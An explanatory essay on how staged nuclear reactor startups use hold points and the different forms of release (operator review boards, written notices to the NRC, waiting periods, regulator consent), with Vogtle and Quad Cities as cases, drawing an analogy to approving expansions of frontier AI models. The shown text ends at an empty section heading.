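# Who approves each stage of a nuclear reactor's startup, and who should approve each expansion of a frontier AI model

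## How a reactor is started in stages and what a hold point is

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which raises steam to drive a turbine. The company licensed to build and run the plant (the licensee, or operator) starts a new reactor in stages. Its staff test the plant without fuel, load the fuel, start a chain reaction at almost no power, and then climb to full power over weeks or months, stopping on the way to test again. Before each step, somebody has to decide that the results so far are good enough. Depending on the country and the licence, the operator's own review board decides, the operator goes ahead after writing to the regulator, or the operator waits for an official of the regulator to approve. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar choice whenever they give a powerful model to more people or let it do more on its own.

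### From cold tests to full power

The standard American description of the sequence is *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The guide is advisory, so an operator may use another method if it can justify it. The NRC decided to revise the guide after a review in April 2023, but its index still listed the 2013 edition as the latest in early 2026.

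**Preoperational tests** take place after construction and before any fuel is loaded. Crews run pumps, time valves, trip alarms, start emergency generators and lift test loads with the cranes. Internationally, engineers divide this work into cold tests, which check that each system functions, and hot tests, which repeat the checks at roughly operating temperature and pressure. The possible failures are the same as in any large industrial plant, such as a leak, a miswired motor or a part that fails in its first hours of use. Past American schedules typically allowed at least nine months for this stage and three for everything after it.

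According to the NRC, nobody can test the main steam valves at high flow, the plant's response to a sudden loss of its whole electrical load, or the behaviour of the fuel itself until there is fuel in the core. Some faults therefore cannot show up before fuel loading, and any approval given before then rests on incomplete test results.

**Fuel loading** brings the first nuclear hazard, an accidental chain reaction. A core's multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, sustains itself at exactly 1, and grows above 1. When *k* is below 1, the core multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by roughly 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten times at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. The neutron count is therefore an early warning, so crews watch it continuously as they add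 fuel and compare it with the predictions for each increment. A senior licensed operator with no other duties supervises, and a separate check confirms that every piece is in the right place.

**Pre-critical tests** begin once the core is loaded with fuel, and they check that the shutdown system will work when needed. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them all quickly, called a scram, stops the chain reaction. Crews time each rod's insertion with the reactor hot and cold, and with the coolant flowing and still. If one rod's time is more than two standard deviations from the rest, the NRC recommends retesting it, for example three more times. Crews also check for leaks, and for vibration as coolant flows through the loaded core.

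**Initial criticality** is the moment when *k* first reaches 1 and the fission reaction, in the words of Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality* (2023), "becomes self-sustaining". Operators get there by withdrawing control rods or, in many plants, by diluting the boron in the cooling water, which also absorbs neutrons. To avoid overshooting, the NRC advises them not to pass through criticality with a period shorter than about 30 seconds. The period is the time in which power grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, so at that limit power rises roughly sevenfold in a minute. Before operators begin, the startup detectors should register at least one count every two seconds, with a signal more than twice the noise, so that the crew can tell how close the reactor is to criticality. Operators also write down beforehand where the rods should be at criticality and what to do if they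 are somewhere else.

**Low-power tests** normally stay below 5 percent of rated thermal power, the heat the core is rated to produce. The new risk is that the core does not behave as its designers calculated. Crews measure how changes in water temperature speed or slow the reaction and how strongly each group of control rods suppresses it. They must show that the reactor will shut down even with its most effective control rod stuck out of the core. A map of the neutron flux can reveal fuel loaded in the wrong place. Some steam-driven safety equipment also runs on heat from the reactor for the first time.

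**Power ascension** takes the plant from there to 100 percent by way of test plateaus, power levels at which the operator holds the reactor while staff run and review tests. Many of the tests recur at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, since a measurement that matched its prediction at one level may not match at the next. Heat, flow and mechanical forces grow at each plateau, and with them the violence of any upset. The harder tests sit at particular levels:

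- At 10 to 20 percent, crews cut off the turbine generator and all outside electricity together.
- At 50 percent in the usual case, they push one strong control rod fully in and bring it back, to see whether the core's heat stays where the models put it.
- At 75 to 85 percent in pressurised-water reactors, the type that keeps its cooling water liquid under pressure, they test control of xenon, a fission product that soaks up neutrons and can make power swing from one part of the core to another.
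- At 100 percent, they trip the turbine, and in another test disconnect the plant from its entire load.

Vibration can interrupt the increase in power. In boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the core, the steam flow can set up a resonance that strains the dryer above the core. If the data suggest that the dryer may reach its structural limit, the operator has to reduce power and redo the analysis before continuing. Throughout startup, the NRC wants the tests ordered so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

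The startup programme continues after a reactor reaches full power. Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia, went critical in March 2023 and joined the grid in April, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power*. When it reached 100 percent power, engineers still had to run tests at that level before the unit could enter commercial operation, according to Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output for the first time*.

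### Why power measures what is at stake

Power is the natural measure for staging a startup because the harm a reactor can do grows with it, though an operator could in principle use the calendar or the number of tests passed. The NRC set out the reasoning, with three grounds, in *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988), a rule on how much emergency planning a plant needs before it runs at low power.

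One factor is the stock of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms that an accident would release. Short-lived products level off at an amount proportional to power, while long-lived ones build up in proportion to power multiplied by time. A reactor run continuously at 5 percent power therefore holds about a twentieth of the dangerous inventory it would hold if run continuously at full power. The actual amount is even lower because many low-power tests take place below 1 percent, those at 3 or 4 percent take a day or two, and the NRC expected a few weeks at most near 5 percent.

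Another ground is that the reactor needs little cooling at this stage. Fission products go on giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped, and removing that heat is the central problem in most reactor accidents. The NRC calculated that ten hours after losing its coolant at this stage, a typical pressurised-water reactor would need less than 10 gallons of water a minute, which the plant's ordinary make-up pumps could easily supply. The last ground is that staff would have at least ten hours to act, even in an unlikely sequence that ended with fission products escaping into the containment building.

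The NRC received nearly 1,700 comments on the proposal, and some of the objections concern how reliably power level indicates risk. Critics pointed out that certain biologically harmful fission products build up within eight to forty days even at 5 percent power. The physics is sound, since iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and is close to its maximum level after forty. Critics added that the crew is least experienced and the equipment newest at this stage, and that some tests involve switching safety systems off. The NRC conceded most of these points but held that the reduced radioactive inventory and heat load outweighed them.

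Others raised Chernobyl, where the reactor was at low power when it exploded in 1986. The NRC gave two replies. First, the reaction in Soviet reactors of that type could speed up as the cooling water boiled, a property that American designs generally lack or have only in small measure. Second, the Chernobyl reactor had been running at full power beforehand, so its inventory of radioactive material was already large. Low power is therefore reassuring only if the reactor has never run at much higher power and cannot reach it quickly. Power indicates how much harm a mistake would do but is a poor guide to how likely a mistake is, and mistakes may well be most likely in the early stages.

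The NRC notes that defects are easier to repair while the plant has produced little power and few fission products, which is a good reason to look for them at that stage. The 5 percent threshold is still in force. Under the federal regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that last checked them in August 2026, a licence limited to fuel loading and operation at up to 5 percent power requires no federal review of off-site emergency preparedness.

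### Hold points, witness points and the four forms of release

A hold point is a point in a programme of work that may not be passed until a named party releases it. In a reactor startup, it bars the reactor from leaving a test plateau, which is the power level at which the reactor sits. The NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power as a minimum for pressurised-water reactors, and at corresponding combinations of power and coolant flow for boiling-water reactors.

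The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, covers hold points at more length in its *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*. Regulators use hold points above all where the next activity is irreversible or would make the previous one hard to check. First criticality meets both conditions, because irradiation of the core cannot be undone. The delivery of fresh fuel to the site is usually a hold point as well, because the radiation risk is limited until then. If an inspection finds a serious departure from the design, the regulator may require a repair plan and make its completion a further hold point.

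At a witness point, by contrast, the regulator wants to watch an activity, but the next activity can begin without its approval. The IAEA gives an emergency exercise as an example. An inspector who sees bad work may still have it stopped. The same activity, such as first criticality or a step up in power, can be a hold point under one regulator and a witness point under another.

Under the IAEA's account, the licensee's own organisation, the regulator, or both may release a hold point. In practice there are four arrangements.

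| Form of release | Who decides | What the regulator must do | What the regulator's silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal release | The licensee's review board or manager | Nothing | Nothing, since nobody has asked |
| Release by notice | The licensee, by certifying in writing that the stage is complete | Receive the notice | Nothing, since sending the notice already permits the next stage |
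| Release by notice and waiting period | The licensee, unless the regulator tells it to stop within a fixed time | Review the licensee's evaluation in time to object | Permission, once the time is up |
| Release by consent | A named official of the regulator | Review the results and approve in writing | The next stage stays forbidden |

Internal release and release by notice are both forms of self-certification, in which the party that did the work declares that it met the requirements. Southern Nuclear's *Completion of Power Ascension Tests* records that Vogtle Unit 3's licence required its operator to send written notices. Canada, by contrast, uses hold points that only the regulator can release. In the United Kingdom, according to the IAEA, the regulator usually gives separate consents for testing without fuel and testing with it. One startup can also combine these forms, with consent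 for loading fuel and internal release between plateaus.

The arrangements differ most in the last column of the table. If the regulator is short of staff and a file goes unread for a month, a reactor under release by consent stands idle and the operator bears the cost, whereas a reactor under a waiting period moves up to the next power level before anyone outside the company has looked at the results. The IAEA advises operators and regulators to plan the rise in power together, partly so that a reactor that has passed its tests does not have to shut down while it waits for an operating licence.

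The regulator can leave a release to the operator without giving up its power to stop the reactor, because under the IAEA's standards it can order a shutdown at any time if it believes that safety is compromised. The licensee keeps the prime responsibility for safety even when an official has signed the release.

### Expansions of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an expansion is any step that gives it more users, more permissions or wider access. Access might widen from a few researchers to the whole staff, then to selected customers, then to general release, or a model that only answered questions might be allowed to act on live computer systems. Use inside the company counts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the developer gave a model trained for long-running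 tasks limited internal use, saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, and paused access. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence. As with a reactor, some faults appear only in use, and each expansion increases what a fault can affect, but developers have no agreed number for models comparable to a reactor core's percent of rated power. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence from one stage is good enough to begin the next, and it could be the developer, a government institute or an outside auditor.

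## How the operator's own review board releases a test stage

Southern Nuclear started up Vogtle Units 3 and 4, twin reactors in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. The company itself decided when each reactor could move to the next power plateau, including the steps from 25 to 50 percent power and from 50 to 75. It had to write to the NRC at certain milestones, and NRC inspectors watched some of the tests and reviewed some of the results. The NRC had most of its influence years earlier, when it reviewed how the company planned to make those decisions.

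### What the NRC reviews beforehand

A company applying for a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, has to describe its test programme in the application. In *Verification Programs*, its guidance for these applicants, the NRC asks how the company will approve the test data at each plateau before raising power, and how it will notify the people responsible when a result misses its acceptance criterion. NRC staff then assess the answers against chapter 14 of the Standard Review Plan, the agency's manual for its own reviewers. Under an early version of that chapter, reviewers look at how the company will keep staff to the approved procedures, how it may change a procedure, how it will start repairs during testing, and how it will evaluate the results. The plant has not been built at this point, so the reviewers have no test results and judge how the company plans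 to make decisions.

The NRC lets the operator choose who decides. In Regulatory Guide 1.68, on initial test programmes, it asks only that "designated personnel or groups" evaluate and approve the relevant results at each hold point. In 1991, NRC staff pressed General Electric, which was seeking approval for a new boiling-water design, to specify whose approval an operator would need before going up to the next plateau. GE replied in *Item by Item Responses to Staff Comments on Chapter 14* (1991) that this would depend on how each plant owner organised itself.

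The agency can still insist on detail. The plan for Vogtle began as text for another proposed plant, Bellefonte, according to the NRC's *Initial Test Programs*, a chapter of its safety evaluation for Vogtle. In 2008, NRC staff asked the Bellefonte applicant who would run the tests and with what authority. The applicant replied that its application needed no changes. The staff disagreed and asked again, and in January 2009 the applicant proposed a full description of the bodies involved, which the NRC later accepted for Vogtle.

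In 2023 the NRC decided to revise Guide 1.68. Its staff knew of no problems with the guide's technical content, but wanted to merge it with two companion guides and update its references to international standards. A draft was due by the end of June 2024, but no new edition had appeared by then. The 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in 2026 may bring a bigger change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. Anyone writing a test programme now should check for newer editions of both the guide and the review plan.

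### Who sits on the reviewing bodies

The main body in the Vogtle plan is the joint test working group. Its members come from the plant's operations staff, Westinghouse (which designed the reactor), the architect-engineer (the firm in charge of the wider plant design), and the groups that support the tests. They oversee planning and scheduling, approve test procedures, and evaluate results. The plant manager then approves the results.

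Other plants have used a similar mix. Millstone's *Initial Test Program* (2023) lists the startup posts at Unit 3 of the Connecticut plant, including a Westinghouse startup manager, an advisory engineer from the architect-engineer, the plant's own startup supervisor and a quality-assurance supervisor.

Vogtle's independence rule covers the people who devise and run the tests. The company's startup manual must include checks that they did not design the system being tested and are not responsible for its performance. Designers may still help evaluate the results, and Westinghouse has a seat on the working group. The rule also doesn't prevent reviewers from being responsible for the schedule. The manager who heads the test organisation is responsible for carrying out its schedule, and the startup manager, who takes part in the working group, draws up the detailed timetable.

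The NRC's guidance does not prescribe a chair or a quorum for the working group. Such rules are more typical of the plant operations review committee, a standing panel of department heads that advises the plant manager on safety at many American plants. At reactors licensed in the 1980s, a quorum was typically the chair or a deputy plus four members. The plant manager could overrule the committee but had to report the disagreement to senior management in writing.

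### From a written procedure to the next plateau

Test engineers first write the procedure, including its prerequisites, steps and acceptance criteria. The firms that designed the equipment help set the criteria because they know what the safety analysis assumed. The NRC wants each criterion to allow for the uncertainties in that analysis. For example, if the analysts assumed that an instrument could be off by 2 percent, a reading within 2 percent of the limit should not count as a pass.

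The working group reviews and approves the procedure. The company makes it available to NRC inspectors about 60 days before the test and, under NRC guidance, should tell them promptly about later changes. This makes it harder to change a criterion after the result is known, because a dated copy of the procedure exists outside the test team.

On the day of the test, startup engineers confirm that the prerequisites are met and coordinate the work, and staff sign off each step. If someone carelessly certifies that an instrument is calibrated when it is not, the working group may approve an unreliable result because the records show no problem.

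When something goes wrong, staff enter it in the corrective action programme, the plant's running record of problems and its responses to them. Entries include equipment failures, missed criteria and test exceptions (departures from the procedure or the expected result). If the design may be the cause, the designers have to help resolve the problem.

A startup engineer then checks the data against the criteria. The test organisation and the working group review the data, and the plant manager signs last. Before each major phase, the company must also confirm that it has finished every required test and that it can carry out the next ones safely.

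The NRC advises that, before power is raised, the test team consider any transients (sudden changes in the plant's condition), odd behaviour in the core, signs of instability, workers' radiation doses and releases from the plant, as well as whether the tests passed.

The company later sends the NRC a report comparing measured values with design values. Under the Vogtle plan, the report is due nine months after initial criticality, 90 days after the end of the test programme, or 90 days after the start of commercial operation. By then the reactor may have been at full power for months, so the report helps check the company's decisions but comes too late to change them.

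### One measurement in numbers

During power ascension, the operator routinely maps how heat production varies across the core. The peaking factor is the ratio of heat production at the hottest point to the core average. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the designers predict a peaking factor of 1.80 at 50 percent power, with a tolerance of plus or minus 5 percent, so results from 1.71 to 1.89 pass. The licence limits the heat at any point to 2.10 times the core's average at full power. The crew measure 1.93, which is 7 percent above the prediction, so the result fails. The startup engineer records the failure, and the working group has to decide what it means for the next step. If the peaking factor stays at 1.93 as power rises, the heat at the hottest point will rise as follows.

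| Reactor power | Heat at the hottest point, relative to the full-power average | Share of the licence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.97 | 46 percent |
| 75 percent | 1.45 | 69 percent |
| 100 percent | 1.93 | 92 percent |

The reviewers need to know why the prediction was wrong before they rely on the same calculation at higher power, even though the reactor is safe at its current power and looks safe at 75 percent. A faulty detector would not harm the core, but a misplaced fuel assembly or an error in the computer model could make the peaking factor grow with power, and a 9 percent rise would use up the whole margin at full power.

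Real startup reports make the same kinds of comparison. The Vogtle Nuclear Plant report on restarting the older Unit 2 after a refuelling compared measured values with both the design values and the limits in the plant's technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its licence. A measurement that misses its design value usually shows that the engineers have misunderstood something, but the plant is not allowed to operate outside a licence limit.

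### When a result misses its criterion

The working group can have the crew **repeat the test**. This is the right choice when an instrument was faulty or the plant was in the wrong condition, and it is usually the cheapest option. But measurements vary by chance, and a test with a one-in-five chance of passing has about an even chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Reviewers should therefore ask for an explanation of the first result before they accept a better second one.

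The review board can order a repair. *Vogtle 4 start-up moved to 2024* (World Nuclear News, 2023) reports that in October 2023, Vogtle 4 had a faulty motor in one of its four reactor coolant pumps, found during testing, and that the owners moved the start of commercial service into 2024. A repair can also invalidate earlier test results, so the Vogtle plan requires staff to determine after each modification which tests to repeat, and to document the outcome.

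They can **justify the result by analysis**, which means arguing that the plant is safe even though it missed the criterion. The NRC expects this sometimes, since under Guide 1.68 the startup report should include a justification for any equipment the company accepted despite a shortfall. The danger is that engineers may use the model that made a failed prediction to excuse the failure.

The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006), part of the Standard Review Plan, addresses a similar problem at existing reactors whose operators want to raise their licensed power substantially. The agency expects these operators to repeat the original tests from 80 percent power upwards or explain why not. If an operator wants to rely on a computer model, NRC reviewers consider how accurate it is, how far it extrapolates, what equipment it leaves out, and whether engineers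 have corrected it against real events at the plant. The same questions would be appropriate when a reactor misses a test criterion during its first startup.

Or the plant can **stay at lower power**, while engineers investigate or permanently. If the peaking factor in the example had been 2.20, the hottest point would have reached the licence limit at about 95 percent power. The operator could run below that level and lose some revenue while the restriction lasted.

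Engineers settled part of this choice in advance by sorting the test criteria for General Electric's boiling-water reactors into two levels. If a result missed a Level 1 criterion, which reflected the plant's design or safety limits, the operator had to hold the plant in a safe condition, resolve the problem and repeat the test. If it missed a Level 2 criterion, which reflected expected performance, staff investigated, but testing could continue. This guards well against wishful thinking because engineers decide how serious a failure would be before one occurs.

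### How schedule pressure shows in the record

The NRC wants companies to allow enough time for orderly testing and to justify any schedule that is much faster than usual. But it also wants power ascension finished in an "orderly and expeditious manner", and it regards a long delay as a possible sign of poor management or a design problem. A company that holds its reactor at a plateau therefore risks making a bad impression on the NRC as well as losing income.

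One sign of pressure is unfinished work carried from one stage to the next. NRC staff objected to a test programme that allowed some preoperational tests to be delayed until power ascension, after fuel loading. They wanted the company to commit to finishing preoperational testing, including the review and approval of results, before it loaded fuel. The agency also wants companies, as far as practicable, to finish testing the equipment that prevents or limits accidents before the reactor exceeds 25 percent power. An auditor could count the exceptions still open at each release and check how long each had been open. A growing number of old exceptions would suggest that the reviewers were putting off awkward questions.

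Another is a procedure or criterion that changes around the time of the test. Such changes can be hard to interpret, as the record of one Vogtle 3 test shows. Staff simulated a sudden loss of electrical load to see whether the reactor would cut its power to a level that the steam dump system, which carries steam past the turbine, could handle. The NRC's inspection report for April to June 2023, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023), lists three variants of the procedure and seven condition reports, the forms on which staff record problems. The procedure that sets the order of the power-ascension tests also went from version 4 to version 6 between a remote-shutdown test and the trip from full power.

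The inspectors reviewed the results of the load test and had no findings. The seven reports could concern trivial faults, and a plant whose staff report many small problems may be better run than one with no reports. The inspection report lists the documents by number but doesn't include their contents or any test readings, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone changed a criterion after seeing a result.

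Southern Nuclear could also make some changes to the test programme without asking the NRC first. In its *Report of UFSAR Chapter 14 Changes to the Initial Test Program* (2022), the company told the NRC that it had changed some inspection terminology and had determined that the change did not need prior approval. The change was harmless, but the company itself judged that it was small enough to make without asking.

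Staffing can also suffer. The NRC warns against letting overlapping test programmes at one site spread the staff too thinly. Vogtle had such an overlap in spring 2023, when Unit 4 was still in preoperational testing while Unit 3 was climbing to full power. None of these documents shows that the schedule distorted a decision at Vogtle.

### Should the operator decide alone?

The best argument for internal release is that the people in the working group know the plant. They designed the equipment, ran the tests or will operate the plant, so they know which detector drifts and which alarm is usually false. An outside official would have to learn much of this from them. The group can also meet as soon as the data are ready, without waiting for the regulator.

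Supporters can also argue that responsibility is undivided when the plant manager signs last, because the manager cannot blame anyone else for the decision. The licensee is primarily responsible for safety whoever signs, but a company that needs an official's signature may start working to get it and treat it as proof that the plant is safe.

The main objection is that the people releasing the stage also bear the cost of delay, while others would bear part of the cost of an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another week at a plateau would cost the company $7 million and have a 1 percent chance of uncovering a fault that would otherwise cause an accident costing $1 billion. If the company would pay $400 million of that, waiting is worth only $4 million to it, so it would go ahead if it considered only its own interests. Waiting is worth $10 million to everyone together,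 which is more than it costs, so even honest reviewers would make the wrong choice if they shared the company's priorities.

Nuclear operators have their own strong reasons to be careful, because an accident can destroy a plant that cost billions. Vogtle's owners accepted a delay when the pump motor failed. But a broken motor is hard to dispute, while a peaking factor of 1.93 against a limit of 1.89 leaves much more room for argument. Internal release is therefore most trustworthy when the criteria are numerical and somebody outside the test team holds a dated copy of them, and least trustworthy when the decision depends on explaining away a near miss. A company could make these decisions more trustworthy by giving a blocking vote to someone with no part in the schedule, such as the quality-assurance supervisor, and by requiring the plant manager to give written reasons for accepting any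 missed criterion.

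## Notices the NRC must receive before power is raised

Vogtle's plant manager could raise Unit 3 from 50 to 75 percent power without asking the NRC. At four larger steps the company had to write to the agency, and at three of them it could proceed as soon as it had sent the letter, which is release by notice. Operators running an existing reactor above its old power limit have sometimes faced a stricter rule, release by notice and waiting period, under which they sent the NRC their evaluation and then held the reactor at its current power level for 96 hours.

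### The conditions in the Vogtle 3 licence

Under conditions 2.D.(2) to 2.D.(6) of the NRC's *Combined License, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*, Southern Nuclear performs a set of tests at each stage, evaluates the results, confirms that they are acceptable and notifies an NRC director in writing. It may begin the next stage "upon submission" of that notice.

Condition 2.D.(2) covers five preoperational tests specific to the AP1000, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle. In one, crews heat the large water tank inside the containment building, and in another they measure how the parts inside the reactor vessel vibrate. The company must confirm that the results are within the predicted range or "otherwise confirm that the tested systems perform their specified functions". A result outside the predicted range therefore need not block the notice if the company is satisfied that the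 equipment works as specified. The conditions for every later stage use the same wording.

Under condition 2.D.(3), the company may not load fuel until it has sent this notice. Before the pre-critical tests, it also needs a formal NRC finding that the plant meets its acceptance criteria. No other step in the sequence depends on an NRC decision.

Condition 2.D.(4) takes effect when the company reports that it has completed the pre-critical tests. The company may then start the chain reaction and run at up to 5 percent of full power, or 170 megawatts (MW) of heat. When it reports the end of low-power testing, condition 2.D.(5) lets it run at up to 100 percent, but only to carry out tests. It sends no notices at 25, 50 or 75 percent, where the internal boards decide whether to proceed. After the last test and the last notice, condition 2.D.(6) allows normal operation at 3,400 MW.

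| Date | Event at Unit 3 | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2012 | NRC issues the licence | Build the plant |
| 17 February 2020 | Notice that the five special preoperational tests are complete | Nothing yet, since the NRC finding was still to come |
| 3 August 2022 | NRC finds that all acceptance criteria are met | Load fuel and run pre-critical tests |
| 2 March 2023 | Notice that pre-critical tests are complete | Go critical and run at up to 170 MW |
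| 7 March 2023 | Notice that low-power tests are complete | Test at up to 3,400 MW |
| 28 July 2023 | Notice that power-ascension tests are complete | Operate normally at up to 3,400 MW |

The notice of 7 March mattered most, because it raised the permitted power by a factor of twenty. Unit 3 first went critical on 6 March, according to Georgia Power's *Vogtle steps toward operations*, and the company reported the end of low-power testing the next afternoon. It did not owe the NRC another completion notice until the end of power-ascension testing, 143 days later. By then the reactor had already reached full output, as Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output* announced in May. The July notice therefore changed the purpose for which the company could run the reactor at full power, but did not raise the permitted power.

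### What the letters contain and what the NRC does with them

The July notice, *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (Coleman, 2023), is a short letter from Southern Nuclear's regulatory affairs director. She cited the licence condition, stated that the company had completed the tests successfully, and named a colleague who could answer questions. She enclosed no test results, so an NRC official who wanted to check the claim would have had to get the evidence from inspectors at the plant or from the company.

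NRC staff did not plan to reply formally, only to acknowledge receipt. Their internal communication plan, which Gleaves (2024) circulated to colleagues in *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4*, contains draft emails announcing each milestone within the agency. The draft for the pre-critical notice explains that the reactor may now go critical and that "no specific response" to the company's letter is required.

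The company emailed the low-power notice for Unit 3 at 3:18 pm on 7 March. At 4:51 pm, Gleaves (2023) replied in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant ~ Unit 3 Combined License* that the NRC had received it and that no official response was required. The licence had allowed the company to go above 5 percent power during the 93 minutes before this reply.

The gap was longer at Unit 4, where Southern Nuclear sent its last notice on the evening of Friday 26 April 2024 and Gleaves told the rest of the agency on Sunday morning. The delay mattered little because Unit 4 could already run at full power for testing. His email reported the unit's status and was meant to tell the NRC's finance office that it could start charging the plant annual fees. The communication plan also covers messages to resident inspectors, regional offices and congressional staff. It doesn't assign anyone to review test results,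 but communication plans normally don't, and inspectors looked at some results separately.

### The finding that all acceptance criteria were met

The NRC made its only formal decision in this sequence before the reactor held any fuel. A US combined licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry states what the company must check in the finished plant and what result counts as a pass. Under section 52.103(g) of the federal licensing rules, the company may not operate the reactor until the NRC finds that all the criteria are met.

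Vogtle Unit 3 had 398 ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria). Georgia Power's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) describes years of work on the paperwork, which the company finished on 29 July 2022. The NRC reviewed each submission and inspected selected parts of the plant. On 3 August, the head of its Vogtle office signed the finding that all the acceptance criteria were met. In the covering letter to *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, Bowman (2022) told the company that it could now operate the plant under its licence and that the ITAAC were no longer regulatory requirements.

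The NRC could judge 398 criteria in five days because most of the work was already done. The sign-off sheet attached to the letter shows that an NRC project manager had cleared a draft in October 2020. According to the NRC (2022), staff had independently verified that the company had built the plant properly, and Unit 3 was the first reactor to reach this point under the combined-licence process.

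The licence also followed years of review. It builds on two separate approvals, a certification of the AP1000 design and an early permit for the site. To issue the licence in 2012, the NRC had to find reasonable assurance that the company would build and operate the plant as described and without endangering the public.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the NRC based its finding on evidence from a plant without fuel. The finding was a real case of release by consent, but the company certified its own results for everything that can only be tested in a fuelled reactor.

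Southern Nuclear could decide for itself that it had met a requirement of its technical specifications, but it needed the NRC's permission to relax one. In January 2023, between the finding and first criticality, it asked for two urgent amendments to these specifications. One concerned valves that lower the reactor's pressure in an emergency, and the NRC granted it in *Technical Specification Operability Requirements for Automatic Depressurization System Stage 4*. The other allowed exceptions before initial criticality to the rules for the emergency water tank inside containment, and the NRC granted it in *Technical Specification Exceptions for In-Containment Refueling Water Storage Tank Operability*. The company could make some changes to the test programme without permission, but had to report them within 30 days.

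### What a notice adds to an internal decision

A notice gives the NRC a dated claim from a named person, which a purely internal release does not. If a test is later found to have been incomplete, there is little room to dispute what the company told the NRC or when. The agency also learns from the notice that the plant is about to become more hazardous, so inspectors can decide where to spend their time.

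Under condition 2.D.(7), if the company violates any of the conditions from fuel loading onwards, it must report the violation to the NRC's operations centre within 24 hours and follow up in writing. If an engineer discovers, with the reactor at 40 percent power, that the crew skipped one of the pre-critical tests, the company has broken condition 2.D.(3) and has to call the NRC. The reporting condition doesn't itself require a return to lower power, so the company and the NRC would have to settle that under other rules. The condition also works only if somebody recognises the violation. If staff wrongly judge a test result acceptable, the NRC may never receive a report.

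The main argument for release by notice is that the regulator has already approved the design, the tests and the method of evaluating them, so a further approval at each stage might add delay but not much knowledge. The objection is that the NRC has no guaranteed time to review the results before the hazard grows. It can order a shutdown, but it has to find the problem first, and the reactor may be at higher power by then.

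A short waiting period would have delayed Vogtle only slightly. The three notices of 2023 span 148 days, from 2 March to 28 July, and a 96-hour wait after each would have added at most 12 days, or about 8 percent. But the wait would have been almost useless unless the company had also sent its test results, because a letter that only reports success gives reviewers nothing to check.

### The broken steam dryers behind the 96-hour rule

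The NRC has used waiting periods for power uprates, in which an operator raises a reactor's licensed power. The best-known examples followed a series of failures at Quad Cities, an Illinois plant with two boiling-water reactors.

The failed part was the steam dryer, a large steel assembly at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine. The dryer has no safety function, but a loose piece could fall back into the reactor or jam a steam line valve that is needed for safety.

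The NRC (2003) reconstructed the events at Unit 2 in a special inspection. In December 2001 the agency approved a 17.8 percent increase in power. The operator, Exelon, ran its power-ascension tests from 6 to 14 March 2002. On 8 June, 86 days after the tests ended, pressure, water level and steam flow began to change unexpectedly, and the steam was carrying more water. Operators shut the reactor down on 11 July and found that a cover plate a quarter of an inch thick had broken up. Fragments had reached a flow meter in a steam line and the inlet screen of a turbine valve.

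Exelon fitted plates twice as thick and returned to the higher power. The following May the water content rose again, and in June 2003 staff found a crack about nine feet long in another part of the same dryer. NRC's *Additional Flow-Induced Vibration Failures After a Recent Power Uprate* (2004) describes a later failure at Unit 1, where a piece of the dryer measuring about 6.5 by 9 inches went missing. Exelon could not find it, concluded from marks on a pump that it had ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel, and restarted the unit.

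The cause was high-cycle fatigue, in which very many small stresses eventually crack the metal. At higher power, more steam flows through the same pipes, so it flows faster. Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) attributes the damage to an unexpected acoustic resonance. Like air blown across the top of a bottle, steam flowing at the right speed produced a steady tone, and the pressure waves shook the dryer. In the same article, John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute cautioned that dryer problems do not always come from uprates. Industry representatives had also told the NRC that dryers had cracked early in some plants' lives.

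Exelon said the root cause was the industry's lack of experience with such failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, and Pop* (2004) quoted that explanation as evidence that the uprate was an experiment, in which the company raised the power to see what would happen. That criticism is fair with regard to the dryer. It also applies to the NRC, whose approval of the uprate before power was raised did not prevent the failure. The NRC later conceded that both it and the operators had paid less attention to parts without a safety function.

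The inspectors also found a weakness in Exelon's own review. In May 2003, plant engineers justified continued operation by assuming that any new damage had the same cause as the old. Colleagues at corporate headquarters thought that the cause might be different and that the risk of loose parts was growing. The two groups had talked many times but had not explored the disagreement before approving the evaluation.

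This damage took months to appear, so waiting a few days at each power level would not have caught it. A part that vibrates 143 times a second, a frequency that later caused concern at another plant, goes through about 12 million cycles a day, and a fatigue crack may need far more than that. The later licence conditions therefore required operators to measure the vibration and calculate whether it would eventually break the dryer.

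### How the holds worked at Nine Mile Point 2

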